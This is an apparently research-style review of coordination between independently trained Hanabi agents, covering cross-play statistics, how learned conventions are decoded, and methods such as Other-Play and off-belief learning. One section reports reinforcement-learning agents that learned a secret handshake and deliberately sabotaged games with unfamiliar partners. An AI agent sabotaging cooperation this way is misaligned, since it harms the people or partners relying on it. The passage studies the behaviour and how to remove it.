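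This explanation is even less plausible for the Simplified Action Decoder agents. Their self-play average of 23.97 has a standard error of 0.04, which for twelve agents means a standard deviation of about 0.14. No single agent can then have scored more than about half a point below the average, so a lack of skill at the game cannot explain a drop of more than 21 points.

In the same paper, Hu and colleagues also trained a sequence of agents in which each learned to play with the earlier ones, starting from an agent that moves at random. Agents at the fourth level averaged 2.48 in cross-play, almost the same as the Simplified Action Decoder agents. But they averaged only 5.89 with their own copies, so they had barely learned the game. A cross-play score is therefore hard to interpret without the self-play score.

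A high self-play score shows only that an agent plays well in the positions it reaches with its own copy, and an unfamiliar partner may lead it into others. Bard and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to pair ACHA agents with SmartBot, a hand-written program that averages 22.99 points with its own copy. SmartBot works out what its partners know by assuming that they follow its own rules. The ACHA agents made moves that those rules exclude, and SmartBot crashed. Simple repairs stopped the crashes, but the teams still scored zero.

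The compatible agents in Forkel and colleagues' matrices show that good play with a stranger is possible, but not which explanation applies to the agents that fail. A higher entropy coefficient makes agents less likely to settle on an arbitrary code, but it also makes them act more randomly during training, so they encounter a wider range of positions. Either change could help them with an unfamiliar partner.

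### Sixty-six pairs from twelve agents

Researchers can measure any one pair's score almost exactly. Forkel and colleagues can play 5,000 games in about a quarter of a second, while one training run takes more than 40 hours. Most of the uncertainty in a cross-play average therefore comes from the small number of trained agents, and another twelve could behave differently.

Twelve agents form 66 pairs, but at most six of those pairs can be chosen without repeating an agent. The worst Simplified Action Decoder agent is in 11 of the 66 pairs, and all 11 score near zero. Counting them as 11 independent observations exaggerates the evidence, since they all depend on the conventions that one training run happened to find.

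The size of the problem can be calculated. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the score across pairs of independently trained agents, and let $c$ be the covariance between the scores of two pairs that share one agent. Each of the 66 pairs shares an agent with 20 others, so the variance of the average over all pairs is

$$\mathrm{Var}=\frac{\sigma^2+20c}{66}.$$

If sharing an agent made no difference, $c$ would be 0 and the 66 pairs would count as 66 independent observations. $c$ can be at most $\sigma^2/2$, because one agent can account for at most half of the variance in a pair's score. At that maximum, the variance of the mean is $11\sigma^2/66=\sigma^2/6$, the same as for six pairs with no agent in common.

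The usual standard error formula treats all 132 off-diagonal cells as independent. For the Simplified Action Decoder, it gives the reported 0.34. If the two seatings of a pair score about the same, the true standard error is between 0.5 and 1.6. The difference hardly matters for a 21-point drop from self-play to cross-play, but it could easily change the result when comparing two methods whose cross-play scores are a point or two apart.

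The proposal by Forkel and colleagues to train fresh agents for every pair avoids this problem. To get $m$ independent pairs in a two-player game, train $2m$ agents and call the two members of pair $j$ $A_j$ and $B_j$. Then

$$\hat\mu=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}J_{XP}(A_j,B_j),\qquad \hat\sigma^2=\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(J_{XP}(A_j,B_j)-\hat\mu\right)^2,$$

and the standard error of $\hat\mu$ is $\hat\sigma/\sqrt m$. In a game with $n$ players, each of the $m$ teams needs $n$ new agents.

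With twelve agents, this uses only 6 of the 66 pairs. The calculation above shows that the average over all 66 is at least as precise as the average over 6, so there is no need to discard the other 60. A researcher could report the all-pairs average with the more cautious standard error, $\hat\sigma/\sqrt 6$.

Very small samples remain a problem with either formula. When Forkel and colleagues plot Hanabi scores against the entropy coefficient, they use the new estimator with four seeds per point, which gives two pairs. The standard error is then half the difference between two scores, so it is close to zero whenever the two pairs happen to score alike. For the four-player average of 0.31, they use the usual formula and report an error of 0.02. Unlike Bard and colleagues, they put a different agent in every seat, and because they had only four agents, all 24 teams consist of the same four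 in different orders. The 0.02 therefore reflects how much the seating matters, and another four agents could score quite differently.

### Scores that come in clusters

Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* that cross-play scores tend to cluster around several distinct values. Their experiments use Yokai, a cooperative game recently proposed as an alternative to Hanabi, but the same pattern should appear in Hanabi whenever some pairs of agents share a convention and others do not. Scoring lost games as zero strengthens this pattern by moving many middling results down to zero.

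Clusters make small samples particularly misleading. If one pair in ten is compatible and scores 24, and all the others score 0, the true average is 2.4. Six independent pairs include no compatible pair about 53% of the time (0.9⁶), which gives an average of 0 with a standard error of 0. Otherwise the average is at least 4, so no sample of six can give the true average.

A comparison of training settings by Forkel and colleagues shows signs of such clusters. One row, based on four seeds, gives a cross-play score of 5.58 with an error of 8.08. They label the errors in this comparison as standard errors, but this one must be a standard deviation. A standard error of 8.08 over 12 cells would require a standard deviation of 28, and scores between 0 and 25 cannot have one much above 13. A standard deviation of 8.08 still means that at least one cell was above 16, while the average was below 6.

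Wolski and colleagues trained eight seeds for each version of their code and discarded any version whose average self-play score was below 5, which removed 11 of 22. One of the remaining versions still had three noticeably weak seeds. Wolski and colleagues argue that the usual all-pairs average gives such seeds too much weight because they appear in a disproportionate number of pairs. The three weak seeds are indeed in 18 of the 28 pairs, but the expected share is the same if the eight seeds are split at random into four separate pairs. Using each seed once corrects the standard error, but protecting the average from weak seeds requires more seeds or a look at the individual scores.

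### Sorting agents into groups

If scores form clusters, a list of which agents work together is a more useful summary than the average. Sriraman and colleagues describe two ways to find such groups from a matrix. The first is to compare rows, as mentioned in the introduction, which they do with a standard clustering algorithm.

The second method looks for a small number of conventions that can reproduce the whole matrix. Each agent $i$ gets a membership $Z_{is}$ between 0 and 1 in each convention $s$, and each convention has a value $W_s$, the score of two agents that both follow it. The predicted score for agents $i$ and $j$ is

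$$\bar X_{ij}=\sum_s Z_{is}\,W_s\,Z_{js}.$$

A computer adjusts the memberships and values until the predictions are as close as possible to the measured scores, then assigns each agent to the convention in which its membership is highest.

If agents A and C in the introduction's invented matrix belong fully to one convention and B to another, and both conventions have a value of 23, the predicted score is 23 for A with C and 0 for B with either partner. The measured averages are 18 for A with C, 4 for B with A, and 2 for B with C. Partial memberships would bring the predictions closer, but full memberships already identify the right groups.

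In both methods, the researcher has to choose the number of conventions in advance. The row method also has a problem with matrices like that of the Simplified Action Decoder. Agents that fail with everyone have rows that are almost all zeros, so they look alike even though they cannot play with each other. If the researcher chooses too few groups, the algorithm may put several of these agents together.

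The second method assumes that any two agents following the same convention are compatible. This may not hold for Forkel and colleagues' agents, which worked together best when their entropy coefficients were close. If compatibility declines gradually as the coefficients diverge, agents at opposite ends of the range could both play well with an agent in the middle but less well with each other. Sriraman and colleagues tested their methods on simpler tasks with a few conventions known beforehand, and leave open how well the methods work when conventions are numerous or overlap.

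Agents that score highly together may still have different conventions. Hu and colleagues trained two populations of four agents each, with each agent learning by playing with the other members of its own population. Agents from the same population averaged about 23.5 together, and agents from different populations still averaged about 20, so grouping them by score would probably put all eight together. When Hu and colleagues examined how the agents responded to hints, they found that the two populations used colour hints very differently. The agents still scored well together because they seldom gave colour hints.

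## Reading the conventions out of trained agents

To find out what a hint means to an agent, researchers record what the agent does after receiving it.

### A table of responses

A player in two-player Hanabi has 20 possible actions: discard one of five cards, play one of five cards, name one of five colours or name one of five ranks. Researchers let an agent play many games with its own copy and count how often each action follows each action by the partner. For a partner's action $a$ and a response $b$,

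$$P(b\mid a)=\frac{\text{times a player responded to } a \text{ with } b}{\text{times the partner took action } a}.$$

The result is a 20-by-20 conditional action matrix whose rows each sum to 100%. If an agent ignored its partner's last move, the rows would look much alike. A row with most of its weight in one cell suggests a fixed response to that move.

Hu and colleagues computed these matrices from 1,000 self-play games per agent and published a quarter of each, the 100 cells for playing or discarding after a hint. For the Simplified Action Decoder, they compared the agent that had the highest cross-play score with its worst partner, which makes this an extreme example. These are the two agents from the introduction. Agent A hints the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", and agent B reads the same hint as "play your second card".

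The consequences of the mistake depend on who gives the hint. If A gives it, B plays a card that may not fit, which would lose the team a life. If B names the fifth colour because A's second card is ready to play, A discards its first card. The team recovers an information token, but the playable card stays in A's hand, and the discarded card may have been the last copy.

The matrix also shows whether a convention breaks the colour symmetry. If a convention attaches a meaning to the fifth colour alone, that colour's row differs from the other four colour rows. The Other-Play agent that used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card" should have five nearly identical colour rows.

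### Two agents from the same method

Bard and colleagues published full matrices for several two-player agents. The table shows part of one ACHA agent's matrix, in percent. Card 5 is the most recently drawn.

| Partner's last action | Discards card 4 | Plays card 4 | Plays card 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names any colour | 37 to 45 | 0 | 0 |
| Names rank 1 | 0 | 12 | 64 |
| Names rank 4 | 3 | 55 | 31 |
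| Names rank 5 | 18 | 55 | 4 |
| Discards card 5 | 1 | 42 | 0 |
| Average over all actions | 10 | 10 | 9 |

This agent treats all five colours nearly alike. Whichever colour its partner names, it discards its fourth card about four times as often as on an average turn. The choice of the fourth card is arbitrary, but it does not break the colour symmetry. The agent also responds to about 30% of colour hints by playing its first or second card, so something else about the position must determine whether it discards or plays.

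The agents use rank hints to signal which card position to play. After a rank 1 hint, the agent usually plays its newest card, while after a rank 5 hint it plays the card next to the newest 55% of the time. The hint's literal meaning makes that 55% hard to explain, because a 5 can be played only on a stack that has reached 4. The exception would be if the agent hints 5s mainly near the end of the game.

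The row for discards is perhaps the most interesting. After the partner discards its newest card, the agent plays its own fourth card 42% of the time. After any other discard, or after any play, the figure rounds to zero. The discard gives the agent no literal information about its own hand, except by removing one card from the possibilities, so this looks like a signal sent without using a hint token. The quarter of the matrix that Hu and colleagues published would not include this pattern.

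Another ACHA agent, with a similar self-play score, uses the different colours to show which card its teammate can play. If it named a colour to get a card played, the first agent would most often discard its fourth card instead. If the first agent named a colour to get the fourth card discarded, the second would play a card, possibly losing a life.

Separate runs of Rainbow, by contrast, learned much the same code. In the matrices for two of its agents, a rank hint most often leads the partner to play the newest card. After a hint of rank 1, this happens 50% of the time for one agent and 54% for the other, and the two agents' figures for each of the other four ranks also differ by at most six percentage points. Bard and colleagues found no sign that Rainbow agents give particular colours particular meanings. They suspect that the agents have fewer strategies to choose from because they remember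 only the last action.

These percentages are averages over many positions and show only association. The ACHA agent's partner might discard its newest card mostly in positions where earlier hints had already identified the fourth card as playable. To separate a convention from ordinary deduction, researchers need to know how safe the play was based on literal information alone.

### Comparing plays with the literal odds

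Fukushima and colleagues use the literal calculation from the introduction as this baseline. For every card that a player plays, a program they call the literal observer computes the exact probability that it fails, $\hat p_i$, and ignores why the partner chose each hint. Let $y_i$ be 1 if play $i$ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Over $N$ plays, the convention gap is

$$\text{gap}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat p_i-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_i,$$

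in percentage points. It is positive when cards fail less often than the literal odds predict.

Suppose the red stack stands at 3 and a player knows from an earlier hint that one of their cards is a 5. The player draws a new card, and their partner's next hint, "red", points to both cards. The older card must be the red 5. The player can see every other red card except one red 2 and one red 4, so the new card is equally likely to be either. Only the red 4 fits, so playing the new card fails with probability 1/2. The program considers the whole hand at once because looking at the new card alone would leave the red 5 as a third possibility and give a failure probability of 2/3. If players made ten plays at this risk and one failed, the gap between the expected and actual failure rates would be 50 − 10 = 40 percentage points.

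Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap averages zero over many games under three conditions: the shuffle is fair, the player uses only what the game has shown, and the partner's choices depend on the hidden cards only through what those choices literally reveal. Every deck order that fits the record of the game then remains equally likely, so the literal odds are the true odds. In about two million simulated plays that met the conditions, the gap was −0.01 points.

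A positive gap is weaker evidence of a convention than this suggests. When the researchers simulated partners that prefer to hint playable cards, the gap was between 1.15 and 15.5 points. A gap of zero can also mislead, because an agent that plays only cards it has fully worked out has a gap of exactly zero, however much it could have learned from its partner's hints.

The researchers then measured agents trained by off-belief learning, the method from the 2021 paper that introduced the cat and dog game. The first level learns to take past actions literally, and each later level may infer more from them. The figures come from one trained agent per level, which played 1,000 games with a copy of itself, and from the recorded games between people.

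| Players | Literal risk of cards played | Actual failures | Convention gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | 1.57 |
| Level 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | 12.40 |
| Level 3 | 19.1% | 2.2% | 16.91 |
| Level 4 | 22.3% | 2.5% | 19.88 |
| Level 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | 21.68 |
| People | 31.4% | 5.3% | 26.16 |

More than half of the rise happens between levels 1 and 2. Agents at later levels mostly take greater literal risks while failing about as rarely. People have the largest gap but fail more often than agents at every level except the first, so a larger gap does not mean better play.

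The main comparisons cover people, rule-based programs and off-belief learning agents, but not ordinary self-play agents such as the Simplified Action Decoder, so nobody can yet place those agents on this scale. They would probably have a large gap, since they score well with copies of themselves. But the gap measures only how much more often plays succeed than the literal odds predict, so two agents with the same gap could still attach opposite meanings to a hint.

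### Finding the convention behind a gap

In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) divided the gap by situation. They described each play by six features, including the partner's last action, the hints the card had received and its position in the hand. They formed categories from half of the games and measured each category's gap on the other half, so that the same data did not both suggest a category and determine its gap.

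At level 5, about three quarters of the gap comes from plays where the partner names a card's colour and the player plays that card at once. These make up 40% of all plays. Their average literal risk is 41.1%, but only 0.8% of them fail, because a colour hint marks a playable card. People follow a similar rule, and their gap in the same situation is 40.9 points, compared with 40.3 for the agent.

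People also use a convention that the agents almost never use. In 193 plays, a player received a colour hint about one card and immediately played a different card that no hint had pointed to. Based only on the literal content of the hints, 69.6% of these plays should have failed, but only 5.7% did. This fits the finesse, which the players' community teaches, so the method recovered a convention that people had already explained in writing.

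The same approach can trace a bad partnership to a particular misreading. A level 5 agent fails on about 1% of the cards it plays right after a colour hint from its own copy, but on 13.3% when the hint comes from a level 1 partner. The level 5 agent still treats the hint as an instruction to play, but the level 1 agent had no such rule in training. Levels 2 to 5 play together with little trouble, perhaps because each level keeps most of the conventions of the one below.

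### Blocking conventions one at a time

A category with a large gap may not matter much to the score. Fukushima and Puphal tested this on a level 5 agent by blocking conventions during play. Whenever the agent's preferred move was to play a card in the blocked category, they removed that move, and the agent took its next choice. Every test used the same 1,000 decks, so they could compare scores deck by deck.

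Blocking any frequent move disturbs a game, whatever the move means. As a control, the researchers also blocked plays at random, regardless of the hints, as often per game as they blocked plays in a given category. They then subtracted the loss from random blocking from the loss from blocking the convention. The category that contributes most to the gap covers 12.6% of plays and has a gap of 57 points. Blocking it lowered the score by 0.39 points, and random blocking at the same frequency lowered it by 0.27. The difference of 0.12 is the estimated loss from blocking the convention itself, and its 95% interval includes zero. When they blocked three categories with little or no gap, the loss was within about 0.1 points of the random control's, so the control seems sound at these frequencies.

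Blocking the convention lowers the score only a little because the agents can use it in another way. When the researchers stopped both players from playing a card immediately after a colour hint, the agents played many of the same cards one turn later. Plays on cards hinted earlier rose from 34% to 66% of all plays, and the gap for those plays rose from 6.4 to 17.5 points. The average score fell from 24.10 to 22.07, apparently because of the delay. Banning all plays of cards known only by colour also prevented these delayed plays and lowered the score by 5.77 points.

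The researchers then blocked the eight categories that contribute most to the gap. The losses from blocking each category alone added up to 0.77 points, while blocking all eight together lost 1.84 points. This would be expected if the categories can substitute for one another, since blocking one leaves the others available.

General disruption may explain part of the difference. The 1.84 and 0.77 are raw losses, and the joint block took effect more often than any of the random blocks, so the researchers had to extrapolate the control beyond the frequencies they had tested. If the loss from random blocking also grows disproportionately with frequency, some of the extra 1.08 points is unrelated to conventions. The plays themselves provide more direct evidence of substitution. With all eight categories blocked, cards known only by colour and played after a short delay grew from 1.5% to 16.3%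 of plays, still with a gap of about 53 points. The block had left at least one route open, and the agent's overall gap fell by only a third.

These losses apply to one agent with a fixed policy playing with its own copy. An agent trained under the same restrictions might lose less.

### How much remains unread

Hu and colleagues call the conventions of the Simplified Action Decoder agents "inhuman" and hard for people to understand, but people can understand the examples that researchers have decoded. For instance, "the fifth colour means discard your first card" is a simple rule that a person could learn in a minute but could not guess.

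A conditional action matrix would show little of a more complicated code. Bard and colleagues describe HatBot, a hand-written program for five players. The player giving a hint works out a recommended move for each of the four teammates, gives each move a number, adds the numbers and keeps a remainder, which the choice of hint encodes. Each teammate can see the other three teammates' hands, so they subtract those three recommendations to find their own. The rule is public and exact, but the same hint recommends different moves depending on cards that the matrix does not record.

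A learned agent with a long memory could also spread a meaning over several turns. Hu and colleagues found that one of their Other-Play agents used a colour hint either to tell its partner to save a card or to prepare for a rank hint that would clarify the colour hint. They worked this out partly by playing with the agent themselves, since the matrix covers only one action and one response.

The categories of Fukushima and Puphal take more of the position into account. For level 5, they explain 57% of the variation in how far individual plays departed from the literal odds, compared with 21.5% for five broader situations that the researchers defined by hand. The remaining 43% could include chance and differences in risk within a category, as well as conventions that the six features miss. Agents from different runs agree closely on the most common categories, but in rare ones the gap between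 their play and the literal odds can vary widely. In one rare situation, it ranged from 31.5 to 52.4 points across five level 5 agents.

Researchers have decoded only a few striking examples of the conventions that ordinary self-play agents use. Hu and colleagues have not measured how much of the 21-point drop comes from the clash over the fifth colour. Measuring this would require changing only that convention in one agent and replaying the games with the same partner.

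### Agents that fail with strangers on purpose

Two agents can score badly together even if they use the same strategy when both are trying to win. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023) ran into this in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* when they tried to create a varied set of training partners. They trained agents one after another, rewarding each new agent for scoring well with a copy of itself and penalizing it for scoring well with the most compatible earlier agent. They hoped this would force it to find a new strategy.

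An easier way for agents to get a low score with strangers is to learn a secret sign, which Sarkar and colleagues call a handshake, and sabotage the game whenever the partner doesn't respond to it. In their example from Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, one player puts a plate in an odd place at the start. A partner from the same run picks it up, while any other partner goes on carrying onions. If the plate has not moved, the first player stops cooperating. Agents from different runs may divide the cooking in the same way, but their low cross-play score makes their strategies look incompatible.

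Sarkar and colleagues measured the effect in the small game Balance Beam. Two players stand on a line of five positions and must both move at every step. They earn a high reward for landing on the same position, and stepping off the line ends the game with a large negative reward. The researchers trained one agent normally and then a second with the penalty for cross-play. In 16% of the games between the two, a player stepped off the line, which no sensible strategy requires. The two agents scored −0.39 when paired, while the second agent scored 1.62 with a copy of itself, out of a maximum of 2.

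To remove the handshakes, the researchers added mixed-play, in which a game begins with a random mixture of self-play and cross-play moves, then switches without notice to self-play, and the agent earns reward for the rest of the game. An unfamiliar position no longer shows that the partner is a stranger, so sabotage would probably reduce the agent's own reward. At a moderate weight on mixed-play, neither agent stepped off the line, and the second agent scored 2 with its own copy and 0.2 with the first agent. The two still had different conventions, but sabotage had made them look less compatible than they were.

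Ordinary self-play does not reward an agent for failing with strangers, so sabotage is an unlikely cause of the low scores between Simplified Action Decoder agents. Sabotage is a serious concern for agents that researchers have deliberately trained to be incompatible. Sarkar and colleagues point to work on Hanabi in which such agents deliberately ended the game quickly by playing cards that could not fit.

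A conditional action matrix from self-play games would not show this behaviour, since the handshake always succeeds between two copies. Games with strangers would show it more clearly, because agents that misread each other's hints lose lives on cards that might have fitted, whereas a saboteur can also play cards that the literal observer gives no chance of fitting.

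## Training methods designed to prevent arbitrary conventions

Decoding an agent's conventions can show what it and an unfamiliar partner disagree about, but not which choice left open in training allowed the disagreement. Researchers can test a suspected cause by removing that choice and training again. For example, if Hanabi agents fail together because each training run produces its own colour code, then agents that cannot tell colours apart should cooperate, and any remaining failure must have another source. Several methods developed to produce better teammates can serve as such tests, although most change more than one thing at once.

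### Other-Play

Ordinary self-play searches for the two policies with the highest joint score $J(\pi_1,\pi_2)$. In 2020, Hu and colleagues proposed maximising the average score that a policy earns with randomly relabelled versions of its partner:

$$J_{OP}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\left[J(\pi_1,\phi(\pi_2))\right].$$

Here $\Phi$ is the set of the game's symmetries, all equally likely, which in Hanabi are the 120 colour permutations.

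A policy might play its second card after a red hint but not after any other colour hint. In self-play, its partner can rely on this in every game. Under the new objective, red keeps that meaning in only 24 of the 120 colour permutations, so the convention fails four times out of five. A rule that treats all five colours alike works the same under every permutation.

In practice, the program gives each player its own random permutation of the colours at the start of each training game and applies it to everything that player sees and does, so nobody has to construct 120 policies. A card that looks red to one player may look blue to the other, and a hint of "red" arrives as "blue". The hint is still literally true for the player who receives it, because that player sees the stacks and the other cards in the same altered colours. The permutations remove only meanings that depend on a particular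 colour.

Hu and colleagues prove that this objective equals the score of two players who each pick a random relabelling of their own policy and keep it for the whole game. The proof starts from the fact that relabelling both players together leaves the score unchanged. For any extra relabelling $\phi_1$,

$$J(\pi_1,\phi_2(\pi_2))=J(\phi_1(\pi_1),\phi_1(\phi_2(\pi_2))).$$

Applying $\phi_2$ and then $\phi_1$ gives another relabelling in the set. If $\phi_1$ stays fixed while $\phi_2$ runs through all the relabellings, the combination also takes each value exactly once. With $\phi_2$ chosen at random, the combination is therefore as random as a fresh draw $\phi'$, and it is independent of $\phi_1$. Averaging over both draws gives

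$$J_{OP}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\phi_1,\phi'}\left[J(\phi_1(\pi_1),\phi'(\pi_2))\right].$$

The right-hand side describes a pairing of two independently trained agents whose policies are random relabellings of the same policy, and Other-Play trains directly for this pairing. The equation does not cover agents whose policies differ in other ways, such as the "repeat" and "switch" rules in the two-round lever game of Treutlein and colleagues.

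Hu and colleagues added Other-Play to the Simplified Action Decoder, with and without a side task in which the agent predicts whether each of its own cards is playable, discardable or not certain to be either. Each row of the table describes twelve agents, and the mix of network shapes and seeds is the same in every row.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst agent |
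|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified Action Decoder | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| With Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| With card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

Other-Play raises the cross-play score by almost 13 points and lowers the self-play score by 0.04, which is within the error. A policy that treats the colours alike can therefore score about as well as one with a colour code, unlike in the cat and dog game, where such a policy always loses points. The main effect of the colour codes was to lower the agents' scores with unfamiliar partners.

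Card prediction on its own raises the cross-play score even more, although it leaves the agents free to give each colour a different meaning. Hu and colleagues suggest that it encourages agents to act on literal information and confident predictions, but they did not test this explanation separately. In 2021 they trained agents on far more data and found that card prediction no longer improved self-play but still improved cross-play considerably.

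### What recolouring leaves over

Hu and colleagues report that only one of the twelve Other-Play runs produced an agent that used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". They describe it as a colour-hinting counterpart to the usual rank-hinting agents. Recolouring could not remove its rule, because the rule was the same for every colour.

The two cross-play averages imply that the worst Other-Play agent scored only about 0.5 points with the other eleven agents. Excluding it reduces the difference between self-play and cross-play from 8.6 to about 5.7 points. Card prediction alone also produced one agent that scored about 0.5 with the others. When the researchers used both Other-Play and card prediction, even the worst agent averaged about 20.

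This does not show that the combination prevents such outcasts. If one run in twelve produces an outcast, a batch of twelve runs has none about 35% of the time ($(11/12)^{12}$), so the result may be due to chance.

The remaining arbitrary choices matter more in larger teams. In three-player Hanabi, the 2021 paper's Other-Play agents averaged 23.98 in self-play but 17.36 when each player came from a different training run. This gap of 6.6 points was larger than the 2.4-point gap for two players, although both versions have the same 120 colour permutations. As in Tiny Hanabi, three agents from different runs are less likely than two to share a convention.

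### Off-belief learning

Off-belief learning prevents agents from attaching private meanings to a partner's past actions. In self-play, the meaning of a hint depends on when the partner gives it, which in turn depends on how the receiver will respond. Agents learn to give hints and respond to them at the same time, and each training run can settle on a different combination. Hu and colleagues remove this circular dependence by deciding before training how agents should interpret past actions.

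They choose a fixed base policy $\pi_0$ and train a new policy $\pi_1$. Write $\tau$ for what a player has seen and done, and $h$ for a complete history of the game, including the hidden cards. The value of an action $a$ is

$$Q^{\pi_0\to\pi_1}(a\mid\tau)=\mathbb{E}_{h\sim B_{\pi_0}(\cdot\mid\tau)}\left[R(h,a)+V^{\pi_1}(h')\right].$$

$B_{\pi_0}(h\mid\tau)$ is the probability of each history if all past actions had come from $\pi_0$. $R$ is the immediate reward, $h'$ is the history after the action, and $V^{\pi_1}$ is the expected score if everyone follows $\pi_1$ from then on. In Hanabi, training works as follows:

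1. A player in a training game reaches a position and chooses an action.
2. A second network, which the researchers trained beforehand on games played by $\pi_0$, draws a hand that the player might be holding if $\pi_0$ had made every past move.
3. The program puts this hand into a copy of the game and carries out the action there.
4. The partner responds in the copy, using the current version of $\pi_1$.
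5. The learner updates its estimate for the action, using the points earned in the copy plus its own estimate for the position it has reached there.
6. The real game continues with the real cards and supplies the next position.

If $\pi_0$ acts at random, a hint of "red" shows only which cards are red, so the hands imagined in step 2 depend only on that literal information. A secret code cannot earn points because the imagined hands do not depend on it. Hints are still worth giving because the partner in step 4 can use the facts they reveal.

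The 2021 version of the cat and dog game, where revealing the pet costs 5, shows why past and future actions need separate treatment. In off-belief learning, Bob assumes that Alice chose at random, so he ignores the light and takes 0.5 for declining to guess. Alice can therefore earn 0.5 with the light, 1 by ending the game or 5 by revealing the pet. All ten off-belief runs learned to reveal it and scored 5 with every partner. An agent that learns to play with a fully random Bob would do better to end the game for 1 point, because Bob's response would also be random and revealing the pet would earn −5 + (10 − 10 + 0.5)/3, or about −4.8.

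Hu and colleagues prove that, for a given $\pi_0$ and a fixed amount of randomness in choosing actions, off-belief learning has exactly one solution. The value of the last move in a game depends only on the beliefs, which $\pi_0$ fixes. The value of the move before it depends on those beliefs and the solution for the last move, and so on back to the first move. This argument fails in ordinary self-play because the beliefs change with the policy.

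The proof applies only to games in which players take turns. When two players choose levers at the same moment, off-belief learning is the same as self-play and can settle on either lever. Hu and colleagues suggest ordering simultaneous moves and hiding the first move from the player who goes second, but different orders may lead to different policies, in which case the designers would have to agree on an order.

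A designer can repeat the process, using the finished policy as the next $\pi_0$. The table gives the scores from the 2021 paper. In cross-play, each player comes from a different training run.

| Method | Two players, self-play | Two players, cross-play | Three players, self-play | Three players, cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 20.52 | 20.41 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 22.71 | 22.50 |
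| Off-belief, level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 23.19 | 22.85 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 23.38 | 23.02 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 23.98 | 17.36 |

Level 1 scores 20.92 points without conventions. It already knows the colour and rank of more than 60% of the cards it plays. It uses hint tokens quickly, and late in a game it sometimes risks a spare life by playing an unknown card. The best two-player agents score a little over 24, so conventions add only about three points. When two Simplified Action Decoder agents from different runs are paired, they lose more than 21 points because of their conventions.

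Level 1 agents name a card's colour or its rank first, depending on which is more likely to identify a playable card. Level 2 agents expect this pattern, so they infer from a colour hint that the card is probably playable. Higher levels reinforce such inferences. By level 4, the agents rely heavily on them, yet their cross-play score is only 0.34 points below their self-play score. Cross-play therefore fails when each run invents its own meanings for a partner's choices, not simply because agents infer extra meaning from those choices.

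Agents from separate off-belief learning runs work together because they have learned nearly the same conventions, but they do less well with partners that use different ones. Level 4 agents average 21.78 with the colour-hinting agent from the 2021 paper, but only 14.46 with a rank-hinting Other-Play agent. Level 2 agents score slightly higher with the rank-hinting agent, at 15.99, although agents from later levels work better with each other.

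Different runs can also produce different policies at higher levels, as happened above level 1 in the cat and dog game. Hu and colleagues attribute this to rare positions, where estimates are noisy and each new level amplifies the errors of the one below.

### Starting from a random partner

Before off-belief learning, Hu and colleagues tried simpler ways to build conventions from random play. One was the cognitive hierarchy, described in the discussion of score matrices, in which each new agent learns to play with all the earlier ones. Another was k-level training, in which each new agent learns to play only with the agent one level below. Since a random agent has no conventions, the researchers hoped that separate runs would develop similarly.

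The cognitive hierarchy and k-level training both failed. The fifth level of the cognitive hierarchy averaged 7.22 in self-play and 2.04 in cross-play. The k-level scores went up and down from level to level, with a cross-play score of 6.87 at level 9 and 2.05 at level 10. Training five levels of the cognitive hierarchy also took several days, while ordinary self-play reached 23 points in under 20 hours.

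Hu and colleagues later realised that these methods could not have solved the lever game either. With a random partner, each lever that pays 1 earns 0.1 on average and the lever that pays 0.9 earns 0.09, so the first level picks one of the nine better levers arbitrarily and the levels above copy it.

Their two populations of four agents had also broken the colour symmetry in different ways, but this did little harm to their cross-play scores because the agents seldom gave colour hints. A private code therefore lowers cross-play scores only to the extent that agents rely on it.

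Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, got much better results from k-level training. Even when they trained the levels one after another, as in 2020, the fifth level averaged 17.17 in cross-play and 16.97 in self-play. The earlier scores of 2 to 7 must therefore be partly due to the quality of training.

For k-level agents, the small difference between self-play and cross-play scores is misleading, because each level trains with one fixed partner rather than with copies of itself. The fifth level scored 22.77 with the fourth level from its own run but only 17.04 with fourth levels from other runs, because each level had adapted too closely to its training partner.

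Cui and colleagues then trained all five levels at the same time, without changing the game or the random starting partner. Each level learned from the current version of the level below. The fifth level reached 22.29 in self-play and 22.14 in cross-play. It scored 23.47 with the fourth level from its own run and 23.16 with fourth levels from other runs. An extra agent, trained to play with all the levels but mostly the top two, reached 23.29 in cross-play.

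They attribute the improvement to the changing partners. Every policy starts out nearly random, so the level above encounters a wide range of positions and cannot infer much from its partner's moves. To test this, they trained networks to guess hidden cards from the play of a level 1 agent. The guesses were worse when the games came from snapshots taken throughout the agent's training (an error of 1.70) than when they came only from its final version (1.58). An agent that trains with a changing partner has to rely more on literal information.

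Their data also help show whether agents from different runs misread each other's hints or play badly in unfamiliar positions, which is not clear from score matrices. When the levels were trained one at a time, the fifth-level agent lost all its lives in 0.4% of games with the fourth-level agent from its own run and in 19.8% of games with fourth-level agents from other runs, though the second figure varied widely between runs. In over 90% of the lost games, the agent expected to gain from the fatal play and to lose by hinting or discarding. A misread hint could explain why it expected to gain from the play, but hardly why it expected to lose by hinting or discarding, since neither can lose a life. Cui and colleagues conclude that the agents had reached positions unlike those in training. They did not run this check on ordinary self-play agents.

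### Symmetries learned from the agents

Other-Play needs a list of the game's symmetries in advance, and it does not cover arbitrary choices that no symmetry connects. *Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems with a looser definition of symmetry. An expected return symmetry is a relabelling of actions and observations that turns the best self-play policies into other policies that score equally well, even if it does not preserve the game's rules. The method requires the policies to keep some randomness in every choice, weighted by the value of each action, so that a relabelling cannot shuffle bad moves without lowering the score.

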